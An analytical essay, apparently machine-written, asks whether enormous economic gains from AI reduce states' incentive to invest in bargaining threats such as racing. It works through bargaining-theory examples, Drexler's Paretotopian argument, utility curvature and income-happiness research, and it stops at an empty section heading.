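# Do vast gains from AI make it less worthwhile to invest in threats?

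## Surplus, fallback and threat investment

Advanced artificial intelligence may let people produce far more than they do now, and the states and companies that develop it will have to settle, by agreement or otherwise, who gets what. In bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide what they gain by agreeing, what a party gets from a deal depends on what it could get without one. A party can therefore get a better deal by spending to improve its position if there is no deal, for example on weapons or a head start in the technology. Some writers, including the engineer Eric Drexler, think a large enough gain from AI removes most of the reason for this spending.

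The *AI surplus* is the total resources the parties can have with advanced AI, minus what they have now. The *enlargement factor*, G, is total resources after the AI gains divided by total resources today. If G is 1,000, nearly everything the parties will ever divide is surplus.

A party's *fallback* is what it can expect if no agreement is reached. Bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point or threat point. It can differ from the present state of affairs. If two states fail to agree about AI, they will go on developing it in competition and may fight, so each state's fallback depends on how it expects to fare in that contest. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of AI and inspect each other's data centres. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing,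 explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might sign because its fallback is poor. It is behind and can expect to lose the race without a deal, so even an enforced tie would be an improvement.

*Threat investment* is spending meant to improve one's own fallback or worsen the other side's, so as to get a better deal. A state that builds a chip factory because it wants chips is not making a threat investment, even though the factory strengthens its fallback. A rival may find it hard to tell the difference. The threat investment people discuss most in connection with AI is *racing*, which means giving up some safety to reach a capability lead sooner.

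### A bargain over 100 units

Suppose two states, A and B, can share 100 units of resources if they agree. If they do not, each ends up with 20, because conflict and duplicated effort use up the other 60. Agreement therefore adds 60 units. If the states split this gain evenly, each gets its fallback of 20 plus half of the gain, 30, for a total of 50.

Now suppose A strengthens its position and raises its fallback to 40, while B's stays at 20. The fallbacks total 60, so agreement adds only 40, which the two split equally. A gets 40 + 20 = 60 and B gets 20 + 20 = 40.

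The total is still 100, and A never uses whatever it bought. B accepts 40, ten units less than before, because refusing would leave it with 20. A's fallback rose by 20 and its share by 10, so with an even split each unit of extra fallback adds half a unit to A's share. The investment is worthwhile if it costs A less than 10.

B can do the same sum, of course. Say that raising one's fallback to 40 costs 4 units, which the investor pays out of its own share:

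| | B does not invest | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not invest** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 56 |
| **A invests** | A 56, B 40 | A 46, B 46 |

A does better by investing whether B invests (46 against 40) or not (56 against 50), and the same holds for B. So both invest, the division is even again, and each ends up with 4 units fewer than if neither had invested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off.

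The even split is an assumption. It is hard to argue for any other division between two identical states, but real parties differ, and several divisions can then look fair. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong review of the scenario, expects the hardest negotiation to concern caps on the number of robots each country may build. A cap per head of population would cut into China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to caps based on the number of robots each country already has. According to the review, there is no Schelling point here, meaning a solution so natural that both sides would settle on it unprompted. When no division is clearly fair, each side has more reason to ask what the other would do without a deal.

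### Three ways to invest in threats

A party can improve its own no-deal position, as A did above. With AI, this could mean building domestic chip plants, stockpiling hardware, or hardening data centres against attack. That money could have been spent on other things, but some of the cost is recovered because a chip plant is useful with or without a treaty.

It can also worsen the other side's fallback. If A's fallback stays at 20 and B's falls from 20 to 0, agreement adds 80. Each side gets half of that, so the division is again 60/40, because with an even split only the gap between the fallbacks matters. A state might do this by blocking exports of chips, or by acquiring the means to sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. But blocking exports means giving up its own trade, and preparing to sabotage invites the rival to prepare likewise. Worsening the rival's fallback also leaves less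 if the talks fail through accident or misjudgement. The two states would then have 20 units between them, compared with 60 if A had instead raised its own fallback to 40.

The ability to destroy a rival's assets can also support a deal. In an interview summarised by 80,000 Hours as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo explained why the plan would either give each country kill switches over data centres its rival builds after the treaty or put the new data centres in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Computing power would keep growing under the treaty, so if the treaty collapsed, a new race would start with ten or even a hundred times as much of it and run that much faster. Destroying the new data centres would return both sides to roughly their positions before the deal. Because each side holds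 the same power over the other, neither gains a bargaining advantage, and the treaty itself doesn't shift either side's fallback.

The remaining way is to shorten the time to a decisive lead, a lead so large that the other side can no longer resist. This changes both fallbacks at once. Suppose that without an agreement one of the two states wins such a lead and takes 40 units, the other gets nothing, and fighting and waste consume the rest. With even chances, each state can expect 20. If A hurries and raises its chance of winning to three in four, its expected fallback is 30 and B's is 10, and a deal that splits the gain evenly again comes out at 60/40. A small initial edge may be enough, because it compounds in a fast-growing economy. In Alexander's example, the United States grows at 150% a year and China at 100%. If their economies started at the same size, the American one would be about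 nine times as big after ten years.

Like other threats, racing costs money, but unlike them it also makes AI less safe. Kokotajlo compares this to cars. A safe car costs more than the cheapest possible one because it needs seat belts, and a controllable AI likewise takes time and computing power that a racer would rather spend on getting ahead. He thinks it more likely than not that people would lose control of their AIs under present race conditions. The harm would not be confined to the racing state, and both states could lose the whole 100. Racing is also dangerous sooner. A missile built purely as a bargaining chip may never hurt anyone, because it does harm only if somebody fires it, whereas a hurried training run is dangerous while the diplomats are still talking. In the example, the threat is worth making because nobody has to carry it out, but a state that races has already begun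 to carry out its threat.

The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of the current AI race to have much of a lead. If that is right, racers take on a large risk for a small gap between fallbacks. Someone who expects a short lead to quickly become decisive will think the gain from racing is much larger.

### Why anyone expects a vast surplus

All this would also apply to a bargain over fishing grounds, but the total could be far larger with AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI progress stops for some years once AIs match the top human experts, and the signatories use tradable permits for computing power to deliberately limit growth to at most one doubling a year. The economy still roughly doubles every year. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, or about a thousandfold in a decade.

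The scenario's more detailed numbers are somewhat lower. *Plan A by AI 2040* has US output growing by a bit over 80% a year from 2033 through 2039, and ten years at that pace would give a factor of about 360. A footnote in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* puts the growth of world output over the 2030s at about 200-fold, or some 70% a year on average. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan and predicts what would follow if governments adopted it, but puts the chance of anything like it happening at only 5 to 20%. In the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, arrives in 2040, and the epilogue discusses how to allocate galaxies. If that is a serious possibility, a G of 1,000 is rather small.

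Such numbers depend on AI removing the usual limit on growth. An economy can always build more machines, but with a fixed number of workers to run them, each extra machine adds less than the one before. AI and robots that do people's work remove this limit, because factories can then produce workers as well as machines, and the larger workforce can build more factories. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole present economy would be worth something like $40 trillion a year. This is far short of a thousandfold gain, which has to come from the compounding growth afterwards.

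A humanoid robot that works nearly around the clock at $30 an hour produces about $260,000 of value a year, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow with present production methods. Such a robot now costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Mass production might bring the price below $100,000, which the robot would earn back in under five months. This estimate uses today's wages, and the price of the work would fall as robots became plentiful. The gap between cost and value is already wider for mental work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives transcription and routine translation as tasks on which AI costs far less than human workers.

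Economists disagree widely about how much of this will show up in output. According to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of less than 2% to US output over ten years, while others think growth of more than 30% a year is plausible. The simulation model that Potlogea and Ho built at the research group Epoch AI showed growth surging more easily than they had expected. In Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), US growth reaches 15% a year around 2030, but only in the scenario that the company labels extreme.

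Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but doubt that the economy will soon do the same. They grant that standard growth theory allows an economy to double every year, and that a textbook model with ordinary-looking parameter values produces this result. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They argue that explosive growth requires several conditions at once: automation must be fast and reach the whole economy, customers must keep spending on automated goods rather than shift to goods and services that still need human labor or scarce materials, firms must find buyers and invest, AI-driven cyberattacks must not cause great losses, and AI must automate research itself. They have bet that US output per head will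 not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033.

The implications of these views for G are easier to see in levels than in rates, and Moll and Imas also recommend using levels. The table assumes that each rate continues.

| Growth per year | Whose figure | Factor after ten years | Years to a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | middle of Moll and Imas's baseline | 1.6 | 157 |
| 15% | Anthropic, extreme scenario | 4 | 49 |
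| 30% | low guess in *Plan A by AI 2040* | 14 | 26 |
| 60% | high guess in *Plan A by AI 2040* | 110 | 15 |
| 70% | AI Futures Project, world output in the 2030s | 200 | 13 |
| 100% | the scenario's cap on growth | 1,024 | 10 |

Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next decade or so and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. They doubt that a very large G will arrive soon, but leave open whether it will arrive eventually. The date matters for bargaining because a government deciding this year whether to race will give little weight to a thousandfold gain a century and a half away. It must also act on the G it expects, and two governments bargaining with each other may expect very different ones.

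If G is 1,000 in the example, the 100 units become 100,000. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* wonders how strong the temptation to break a treaty would then be, and whether third place would just mean being billionaires among trillionaires. In the example, the reward for moving from 50 to 60 might shrink for either of two reasons. If the fallbacks stay at 40 and 20 while the total grows, A's investment still gains it ten units, but it ends up with 50,010 instead of 50,000. If the fallbacks grow in proportion to the total, A gets 60,000 instead of 50,000, and the reward shrinks only if A sees little difference in value between those amounts, the smaller of which is 500 times what both states together own today.

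## The argument from abundance, premise by premise

Drexler thinks that amounts like 50,000 and 60,000 units would look much the same to anyone deciding today, and that nobody should risk much to turn one into the other. Drexler presented the idea in a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London and in a 2024 written version, both titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Drexler coined "Paretotopian" to describe a future that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

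In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report on AI as a collection of services, Drexler instead considers abundance as a means of defence, since a civilisation with such services could spend "literally astronomical" resources on defending itself. He asks whether the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors might align well enough to bring this about, but leaves the question open. The talk and the essay try to answer it.

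### The diagrams in numbers

Both versions begin with a graph of A's resources against B's. If the total is fixed, every possible division lies on a straight line, along which B loses whatever A gains. Suppose the total is 100 units, as before, and each side now holds 50.

Drexler then replaces the resources with their value to the holder, which economists call utility, and illustrates it with a logarithm. On a logarithmic scale every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $100 million to $200 million. Utility can therefore be counted in doublings. A party that goes from 50 units to 100 gains one doubling, and a party that drops to 25 loses one. If A takes 90 of the 100 units, it gains 0.85 of a doubling and B loses 2.32. Their interests are still directly opposed, but B's loss is far larger than A's gain.

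Next, the total grows by half, to 150. Some divisions now leave both sides better off, but there is still a lot to fight over. If A takes all the gains, it has 100 units and B still has 50. If A takes 90% of the total, B is left with 15, less than a third of what it had. The world economy would take about twelve years to grow this much at 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as its typical rate.

With a thousandfold expansion, the total is 100,000 units. If A takes 90% of that, B still gets 10,000, which is 200 times what it has today. A would have to take 99.95% to leave B no better off than now. If A takes 90%, B breaks even at a fivefold expansion, where its tenth of the total equals the 50 units it started with.

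| Total | Division | A's units | B's units | A's gain in doublings | B's gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A takes 90% | 90 | 10 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| 150 | even | 75 | 75 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 150 | A takes all the gains | 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 150 | A takes 90% | 135 | 15 | 1.43 | −1.74 |
| 100,000 | even | 50,000 | 50,000 | 9.97 | 9.97 |
| 100,000 | A takes 90% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10.81 | 7.64 |
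| 100,000 | A takes all the gains | 99,950 | 50 | 10.97 | 0 |

Drexler concludes that after such an expansion it matters a great deal to get a reasonable share but not very much to get everything. He adds that "greed brings risk", because a party that reaches for a 90% share creates a conflict that would not otherwise exist. Once it accounts for the risk of that conflict, the party should expect to be worse off for trying.

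### The premises

Drexler does not number the steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. AI will multiply total resources enormously, perhaps by a thousand.
2. Each further unit of resources is worth less to its holder than the one before.
3. So a party that can expect a reasonable share gains little more from a larger one.
4. Reaching for the larger share provokes opposition, and with it a risk of conflict and ruin.
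5. The parties understand this before they act, and they face the whole expansion as one decision and not as a long series of small ones.

Therefore each party does best to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

Drexler gives two further reasons for thinking that value tapers off. People can satisfy some desires completely, and information goods can serve everyone at once, so nobody has to divide them. If these make up a growing share of what people want, rivals have less to fight over.

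### Worth less in itself, or worth less than the risk

The third step, that a larger share adds little, can mean two things. A larger share might be worth less in itself as the total grows, or it might be worth as much as ever but seem small compared with what a party would risk to get it.

With logarithmic utility, abundance changes only the comparison with the risk. Going from half of the total to 90% multiplies A's holdings by 1.8, which is 0.85 of a doubling, whether the total is 100 units or 100,000. If A's share of the *gains* is at stake instead, abundance makes a larger share worth more. Going from half of the gains to 90% of them is worth 0.34 of a doubling when the total is 150 and 0.85 when it is 100,000.

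As the total grows, though, the extra becomes a smaller share of what A could gain. The step from half to 90% makes up 59% of everything A could gain when the total is 150 units, but 8% when it is 100,000. Suppose a bid for 90% either succeeds or leaves A with only the 50 units it has today. The bid is then worth making if its chance of success is above 41% when the total is 150, or above 92% when the total is 100,000. If failure could leave A with nothing, a strict logarithm would rule out the bid at any odds, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

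As the gains grow, a larger share becomes worth less in itself only if value tapers off faster than a logarithm. Drexler believes that people's preferences do behave more like this, and observes in a footnote that most people would work harder to double their present income than to double a windfall of $100 million. But the main diagrams use the logarithm. In a footnote to the later summary in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that under logarithmic utility the marginal utility of a greater share of the gains diminishes while the shared interest in achieving them grows. Only the second part is right, because under a logarithm the value of a greater share does not diminish. Drexler puts it better in the main text, where the difference between 50% and 90% "shrinks against the shared interest" in not losing the expansion.

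This matters for threats because not all of them are risky. If a larger share were worth less in itself, states would lose interest even in safe, cheap ways of getting one. If its value is only small compared with the risk, they have a reason not to race but as much reason as ever to stockpile chips. In the earlier example, a stronger fallback moved the division from 50/50 to 60/40. With logarithmic utility, A would give up as much as a sixth of its larger share for this change, whatever the size of the total. So abundance alone does not remove the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section when the investment carries no danger.

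### How much each premise has to carry

The gains have to be large and arrive within the period that decision-makers care about. Ten years of growth at Moll and Imas's baseline would bring the world close to Drexler's case of a 50% expansion, where grabbing is still worthwhile. Even at the growth rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario, the total would only quadruple in a decade, and a party left with a tenth of that would be poorer than today. But past a certain point, more abundance makes little difference. A thousandfold expansion cuts the risk of failure that A should accept to 8%, and a millionfold expansion cuts it to 4%.

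The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that trying to take more is dangerous. If a state with logarithmic utility thought it had a 95% chance of taking 90% of a thousandfold expansion, and would lose only the gains if it failed, it would go ahead. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler gives reasons to expect worse odds. No competitor can predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop or how a war would end if both sides had adaptive AI. If one power did become confident of winning, a rival might see this as a threat to its existence and strike first.

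Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, puts the argument into a payoff matrix. If both sides cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both try to dominate, each faces a gamble between about 100 and −100. Drexler takes the small gap between 95 and 100 from the abundance argument, but the payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma. A state whose rival cooperates gets 100 by dominating and 95 by cooperating. If the rival tries to dominate, the state loses 100 for certain by cooperating but has some chance of winning if it tries to dominate too.

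If an attempt to dominate a cooperative rival can fail, and failure means a loss of 100, then a chance of failure above one in forty makes cooperation the better choice. Abundance makes the temptation to dominate so small that a slight risk outweighs it, but it does not reduce the fear of being the only one to cooperate. Drexler says that informed states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other, and he looks to verification and strong defences to provide that confidence.

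Abundance also affects the other side's willingness to resist, which Drexler does not discuss. When the total is 150, B would rather lose all the gains than accept a tenth of the total, because a tenth leaves it poorer than today. When the total is 100,000, a tenth makes B 200 times richer, and a fight puts that at risk. By the same arithmetic as before, B should accept at most a 23% chance of losing the gains in order to get half instead of a tenth. So a greedy demand is more likely to succeed in a rich world, and less dangerous to make. B still has more reason to fight than A, because B loses 2.32 doublings when an even split becomes 90/10, while A gains only 0.85. A should accept at most an 8% chance of losing the gains to get that larger share. But the expectation that greed will bring conflict seems to depend partly on other motives, such as resentment of an unfair offer or fear of what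 a much richer neighbour might do next.

Drexler is mostly concerned with a party that tries to seize a larger share. A party that invests in threats wants to get a larger share by agreement, so Drexler's argument applies only to the extent that the investment is itself dangerous. Racing is dangerous, but it is harder to see why a state should expect ruin from building a chip plant, unless its rival sees the plant as preparation for a race.

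### One large decision

A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings, and the parties could take it one doubling at a time. Suppose A considers only the next one, from 100 units to 200. An even split gives each side one doubling. Taking 90% would give A 1.85 doublings and leave B with 20 units, less than half of its current 50. If A lost only the growth from that doubling when its bid failed, it could accept a 46% chance of failure. After an even split, the same temptation would return at each later doubling. A party that never looks further ahead would be in something like Drexler's moderate expansion ten times, and would never face a single choice over the whole expansion, in which greed looks pointless.

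This is why Drexler insists that decision-makers must in effect face a single step. They can still decide step by step, as long as each time they count all future gains among what they could lose in a conflict. A state that expected a failed grab in the first year to prevent the other nine doublings would be about as cautious as one that settled the whole division in advance. But looking further ahead can also make a state less cautious, since a small early lead may compound into a large one.

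The argument also requires the parties to expect the abundance, and in 2018 Drexler thought they did not. He thought serious policy people would not discuss the prospect, and that the technologies they found credible did not overlap at all with those that physics and engineering make realistic. Part of his talk was therefore a plan for making the premise true. Analysts would work out policies and draft agreements through unofficial contacts between rival countries, so that these would be ready when a "hard shove" from reality discredited the old assumptions. Fighting over resources in the South China Sea would then look absurd. Each institution would also need to know that the others knew this, because a state that understands the argument still has reason to arm if it doubts that its rival understands it.

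Drexler has kept to this approach. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* accepts that states will go on competing in the near term and asks them to prepare contingency plans for a late change of course. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admirer's guide, calls the method strategic judo, which means shaping the situation so that the powerful pursue good outcomes in their own interest, instead of pushing for those outcomes directly. It also lists questions on which Drexler has written little, including how such a world might go badly wrong.

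### What the diagrams take for granted

Each point on the graph represents resources that the parties will keep. If A ends up with 90,000 units and can later use them to take B's 10,000, then B has not gained 7.64 doublings, and it should resist the division now, while it still can. An even split has the same problem if one side can later overpower the other. Drexler recognises this, and argues that good enough defences could make unequal holdings safe. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says explicitly that abundance addresses motivation but not security. The argument therefore needs the further premise that no party can take another's share after they have agreed on the division.

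The axes also measure absolute amounts, so a party's position depends only on what it has, not on how much the other has. If A cares about being ahead of B, a thousandfold expansion with an even split brings it no closer to what it wants. Drexler partly allows for this, conceding that a taste for power over others remains a problem and that the payoff matrix may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or regaining sacred national soil.

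Finally, the graph doesn't show what happens if the parties fail to agree. The calculations above assumed that the whole expansion depends on agreement, so a failed bid sends A back to its 50 units. If A could still expect 10,000 units after a failed bid, because it would go on building AI and robots by itself, it would have much less to lose. It should then accept a risk of failure of up to 27% in a bid for 90%, rather than 8%.

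## Diminishing marginal utility and how fast it must fall

The calculations so far assumed that each doubling of resources adds the same value, so one more unit is worth half as much to someone who has twice as many. For a state or a person, the value of an extra unit might fall faster or slower than this, and the argument from abundance leads to very different conclusions depending on how fast it falls.

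### Curvature

Economists often express the steepness with a single number, the curvature, which they write as γ (gamma). Let c be what a party has, as a multiple of what it has today. Its utility is then

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

When γ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm, ln c, which the formula approaches as γ approaches 1. Today's holdings (c = 1) have a utility of zero whatever γ is. Marginal utility, the worth of one more unit, is 1/c^γ.

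With γ = 0, utility is c − 1, so marginal utility never falls and the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first.

With γ = 1, marginal utility is inversely proportional to what a party has. Matthew Killingsworth, who studies income and happiness at the Wharton business school, gives an example in the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. The money a company spends on raises should buy 100 times as much happiness if it goes to people earning $40,000 a year instead of people earning $4 million.

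With γ = 2, the same sum would buy 10,000 times as much. Utility becomes 1 − 1/c, which can never exceed 1. The first doubling of a party's resources takes its utility halfway to this ceiling, and all later growth combined adds only as much utility as that first doubling. Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1, which is why γ also matters so much in the economist Charles Jones's model of how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth.

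### Half or nine tenths

A and B each hold 50 units today. If the total grows by a factor of G and they split it evenly, each ends up with G times what it has now. If A takes 90%, it ends up with 1.8G times what it has now.

With γ = 1, A gets a utility of ln G from the even split and ln(1.8G) from taking 90%. The difference is ln 1.8, or 0.588, whatever the value of G. (This is the 0.85 of a doubling from before, since a doubling is worth ln 2, or 0.693.) The shared gain, which is each side's improvement on today from an even split, does grow with G. It is ln 1.5 = 0.41 if the total grows by half, and ln 1,000 = 6.91 after a thousandfold expansion. The extra 0.588 from taking 90% is therefore 145% of the shared gain in the first case and 8.5% in the second.

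With γ = 2, the extra utility from the larger share is 1/G − 1/(1.8G), or about 0.44/G, so it shrinks in absolute terms as G grows. After a thousandfold expansion, it is a thousandth of what it would be without growth. With γ = 0, the extra utility is 0.8G, which grows in proportion to the total.

| Curvature | Extra from 90%, G = 1.5 | Extra from 90%, G = 1,000 | Extra ÷ shared gain, G = 1.5 | Extra ÷ shared gain, G = 1,000 |
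|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 800 | 240% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 21.6 | 186% | 35% |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 145% | 8.5% |
| 1.26 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 127% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.0004 | 89% | 0.04% |

The units of utility differ between rows, so only the percentages can be compared across them. In general, the extra utility from the larger share is proportional to G^(1−γ). When γ is below 1, this extra grows with G and never falls below a fixed percentage of the shared gain. For γ = 0.5, that percentage is 34%.

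Curvature affects how much a bargainer will give up for a larger share only if the bargainer pays with something other than that share. Suppose again that a stronger fallback moves the division from 50/50 to 60/40. If A can pay out of its enlarged share, it will give up as much as a sixth of that share under every curve in the table, including the logarithm. But states usually pay for chip plants and weapons in advance, out of present budgets. If A gives the same weight to its wellbeing now and after a thousandfold expansion, it would give up as much as 8.3 of its 50 units today with γ = 1, 1.5 units with γ = 1.26, and less than a hundredth of a unit with γ = 2. The investment that cost 4 units in the first bargaining example would therefore be worthwhile at γ = 1 but not at γ = 1.26.

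But a larger share may last for decades, while the state pays only once. If A weighs thirty years of the larger share against one year's spending, it would give up more than half of that year's resources at γ = 1.26, but only half a percent at γ = 2. So a curvature slightly above 1 does little to restrain a patient state's spending.

### The view from today

In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes the logarithmic result but notes that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. Drexler infers that the value of an outcome depends on the person's position when choosing, and therefore claims that the gap between half and 90% becomes relatively small "as seen from the initial position".

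The example doesn't need a special viewpoint, because under a fixed curve with γ = 2, going from $100 million to $200 million a year is worth a thousandth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The viewpoint would matter if the same person, once used to $100 million a year, came to want $200 million as badly as they had once wanted $200,000. In that case the parties' indifference to a larger share would be real but temporary. Two states could happily settle for half each today and find, once they were rich, that the other half mattered again, so a treaty would have to hold even after their preferences changed.

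Psychologists have good evidence that people judge outcomes from a reference point. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people attach value to gains and losses more than to final wealth. Each further gain adds less value than the one before, and a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky (1984), someone considering a $20 bet on a coin toss thinks about winning or losing $20, and rarely about total wealth plus or minus $20.

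This supports Drexler's inference only in part. In the later article, Kahneman and Tversky were describing how people think about relatively small outcomes, and a thousandfold expansion is not small. The inference also requires people to judge gains from today's position and the value they place on further gains to fall quickly from there. If the value of a gain rose with its square root, a party starting from today's position would still value a nine-tenths share about 34% more than a half share after any very large expansion.

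### The share one feels entitled to

The reference point can also move away from today's holdings. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) reviews evidence that a change of reference point often reverses people's preferences, even when no risk is involved. Suppose a state comes to regard half of the AI surplus as its due, perhaps because its leaders have promised it to the public. An offer of 40% of the 100,000 units would multiply the state's holdings by 800, but the state would experience the offer as a loss of 10,000 units.

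Two states can easily hold claims that add up to more than the total. China and the United States might each support the formula for robot caps that favours it and sincerely think it fair. If each believes it deserves 60%, an even split gives both less than they think they deserve. With logarithmic utility, getting 50% instead of 60% lowers utility by 0.18, or perhaps 0.36 if losses count double, whatever the size of G. Drexler's comparison also fails here, because each state already takes its own part of the shared gain of 6.91 for granted, so that gain no longer outweighs the loss.

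Experiments on fairness give a rough estimate of how much people mind getting a smaller share than someone else. Many use a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which an outcome's value to a person is their own payoff, minus a fraction of the amount by which someone else gets more, or minus another fraction of the amount by which someone else gets less. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found that the first fraction averaged 0.467 and the second 0.331.

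If B had these preferences, an offer of 10,000 units out of 100,000 would be worth 10,000 minus 0.467 × 80,000, or about −27,000, to B. B would rather refuse and leave both sides at 50 units. It would turn down any share below about 24% of the total, and further abundance would not lower that threshold. At the ends of the 95% interval for the 0.467 figure, the threshold would be 19% or 28%. A, who dislikes being ahead, would value a 90% share at about 63,500 units and an even split at 50,000. A would still prefer the larger share, but by 13,500 units instead of the full difference of 40,000.

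This B is much more stubborn than the purely self-interested B in the earlier calculations, so a greedy demand is that much more dangerous. But I expect the real difference to be smaller than in the model.

It treats B's own gains as linear, and researchers estimated the fractions mostly from individuals dividing modest sums. Someone who would refuse one dollar out of ten might be less willing to refuse a 200-fold rise in income.

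### What wellbeing surveys show

Researchers have tried to estimate how utility changes with income by comparing how people with different incomes feel. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed 450,000 answers to a daily survey of Americans. Reports of happiness and enjoyment rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. If that held for everyone, neither half nor nine tenths of the gains from AI would improve a rich party's daily mood.

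*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth 2021) reached the opposite conclusion. A smartphone app asked 33,391 employed Americans at various moments how they felt right then, and collected 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale. Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, well past $200,000, as expected if γ = 1.

The two sides then reanalysed the smartphone data together. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that happiness levels off at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Money may not relieve the troubles they still have at that income, such as bereavement or depression. The line stays straight in the middle of the distribution and becomes steeper above $100,000 among the happiest 30%. The older survey had missed this because nearly all reasonably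 happy people gave the same answers to its yes-or-no questions.

Median happiness differs by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, which is roughly four doublings at 1.2 points each. If this trend continued, a thousandfold expansion would add about 12 points, and taking 90% of the expanded resources instead of half would add about one more. But the highest income bracket in the data is $625,000, while a thousandfold increase would take a household from $75,000 to $75 million.

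The straight-line relationship may not hold up to the highest incomes in the data. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Bennedsen (2024) pointed out that the joint analysis had taken its $100,000 dividing line from the 2010 study. When Bennedsen estimated the dividing point from the data instead, it fell between $175,000 and $250,000, and happiness was flat above it for both happy and unhappy people. Only about 9% of the sample reported incomes of $250,000 or more, and Bennedsen calls for more research before drawing firm conclusions.

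Studies of life satisfaction, which ask people to judge their lives as a whole, disagree in the same way. *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (2018) used answers from 1.7 million people and put the plateau at $95,000. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, published by the French statistics office, puts it at €30,000 in France and €80,000 in the United States, though in the American data satisfaction keeps rising above that level, but more slowly. Killingsworth, by contrast, found no sign of a plateau when he compared ordinary earners with millionaires and members of the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale and the wealthiest groups close to 6. This is the only one of these comparisons that includes fortunes near the scale Drexler has in mind, though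 it cannot show that the money caused the satisfaction.

The slopes in the joint study measure happiness per unit of *log* income, so if they are equal at $40,000 and $400,000, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much at the higher income. Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, therefore draw too much from the study when they take it as evidence that the marginal utility of income does not diminish. The Happier Lives Institute, a charity research group, points out in *Can money buy happiness?* (2025) that the data look much more like a plateau when redrawn on an ordinary dollar axis. The article also describes the best causal evidence, a summary of 45 studies in which people in poorer countries received cash and became lastingly happier. Those studies cover people with low incomes, while the argument about abundance depends on what happens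 at high incomes.

### Estimates of γ

Economists need a value of γ for taxation and cost-benefit analysis. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated it from six happiness surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Their estimates were all between 1.19 and 1.34. At those values, a thousandfold expansion reduces the extra utility from a 90% share to between 2 and 4% of the shared gain. In absolute terms, that extra utility falls to between a tenth and a quarter of what it would be without growth.

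Other methods estimate γ from how households shift spending between years when interest rates change, or from how their demand for food responds to income and prices. Individual estimates vary widely, but their averages mostly lie between 1 and 2. This range doesn't settle the argument, because a patient state would still spend heavily on a stronger fallback if γ were near 1 but almost nothing if it were near 2.

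Better surveys may not settle how high γ is. To estimate it, researchers compare what a dollar adds at different incomes, which requires assuming that a step from 4 to 5 on the scale means as much as a step from 8 to 9. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found in experiments that people depart only slightly from this even spacing. But their recalculation of more than 40,000 published estimates showed that even slight departures considerably changed the relative sizes of effects, although the direction of most effects held up. If people near the top of the scale need a bigger improvement to move up a step, the surveys make γ look higher than it is. The economist James Hammitt (2026) argues more generally that every method of estimating how the value of income changes requires strong assumptions, so choosing a figure takes judgement.

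### From households to states and companies

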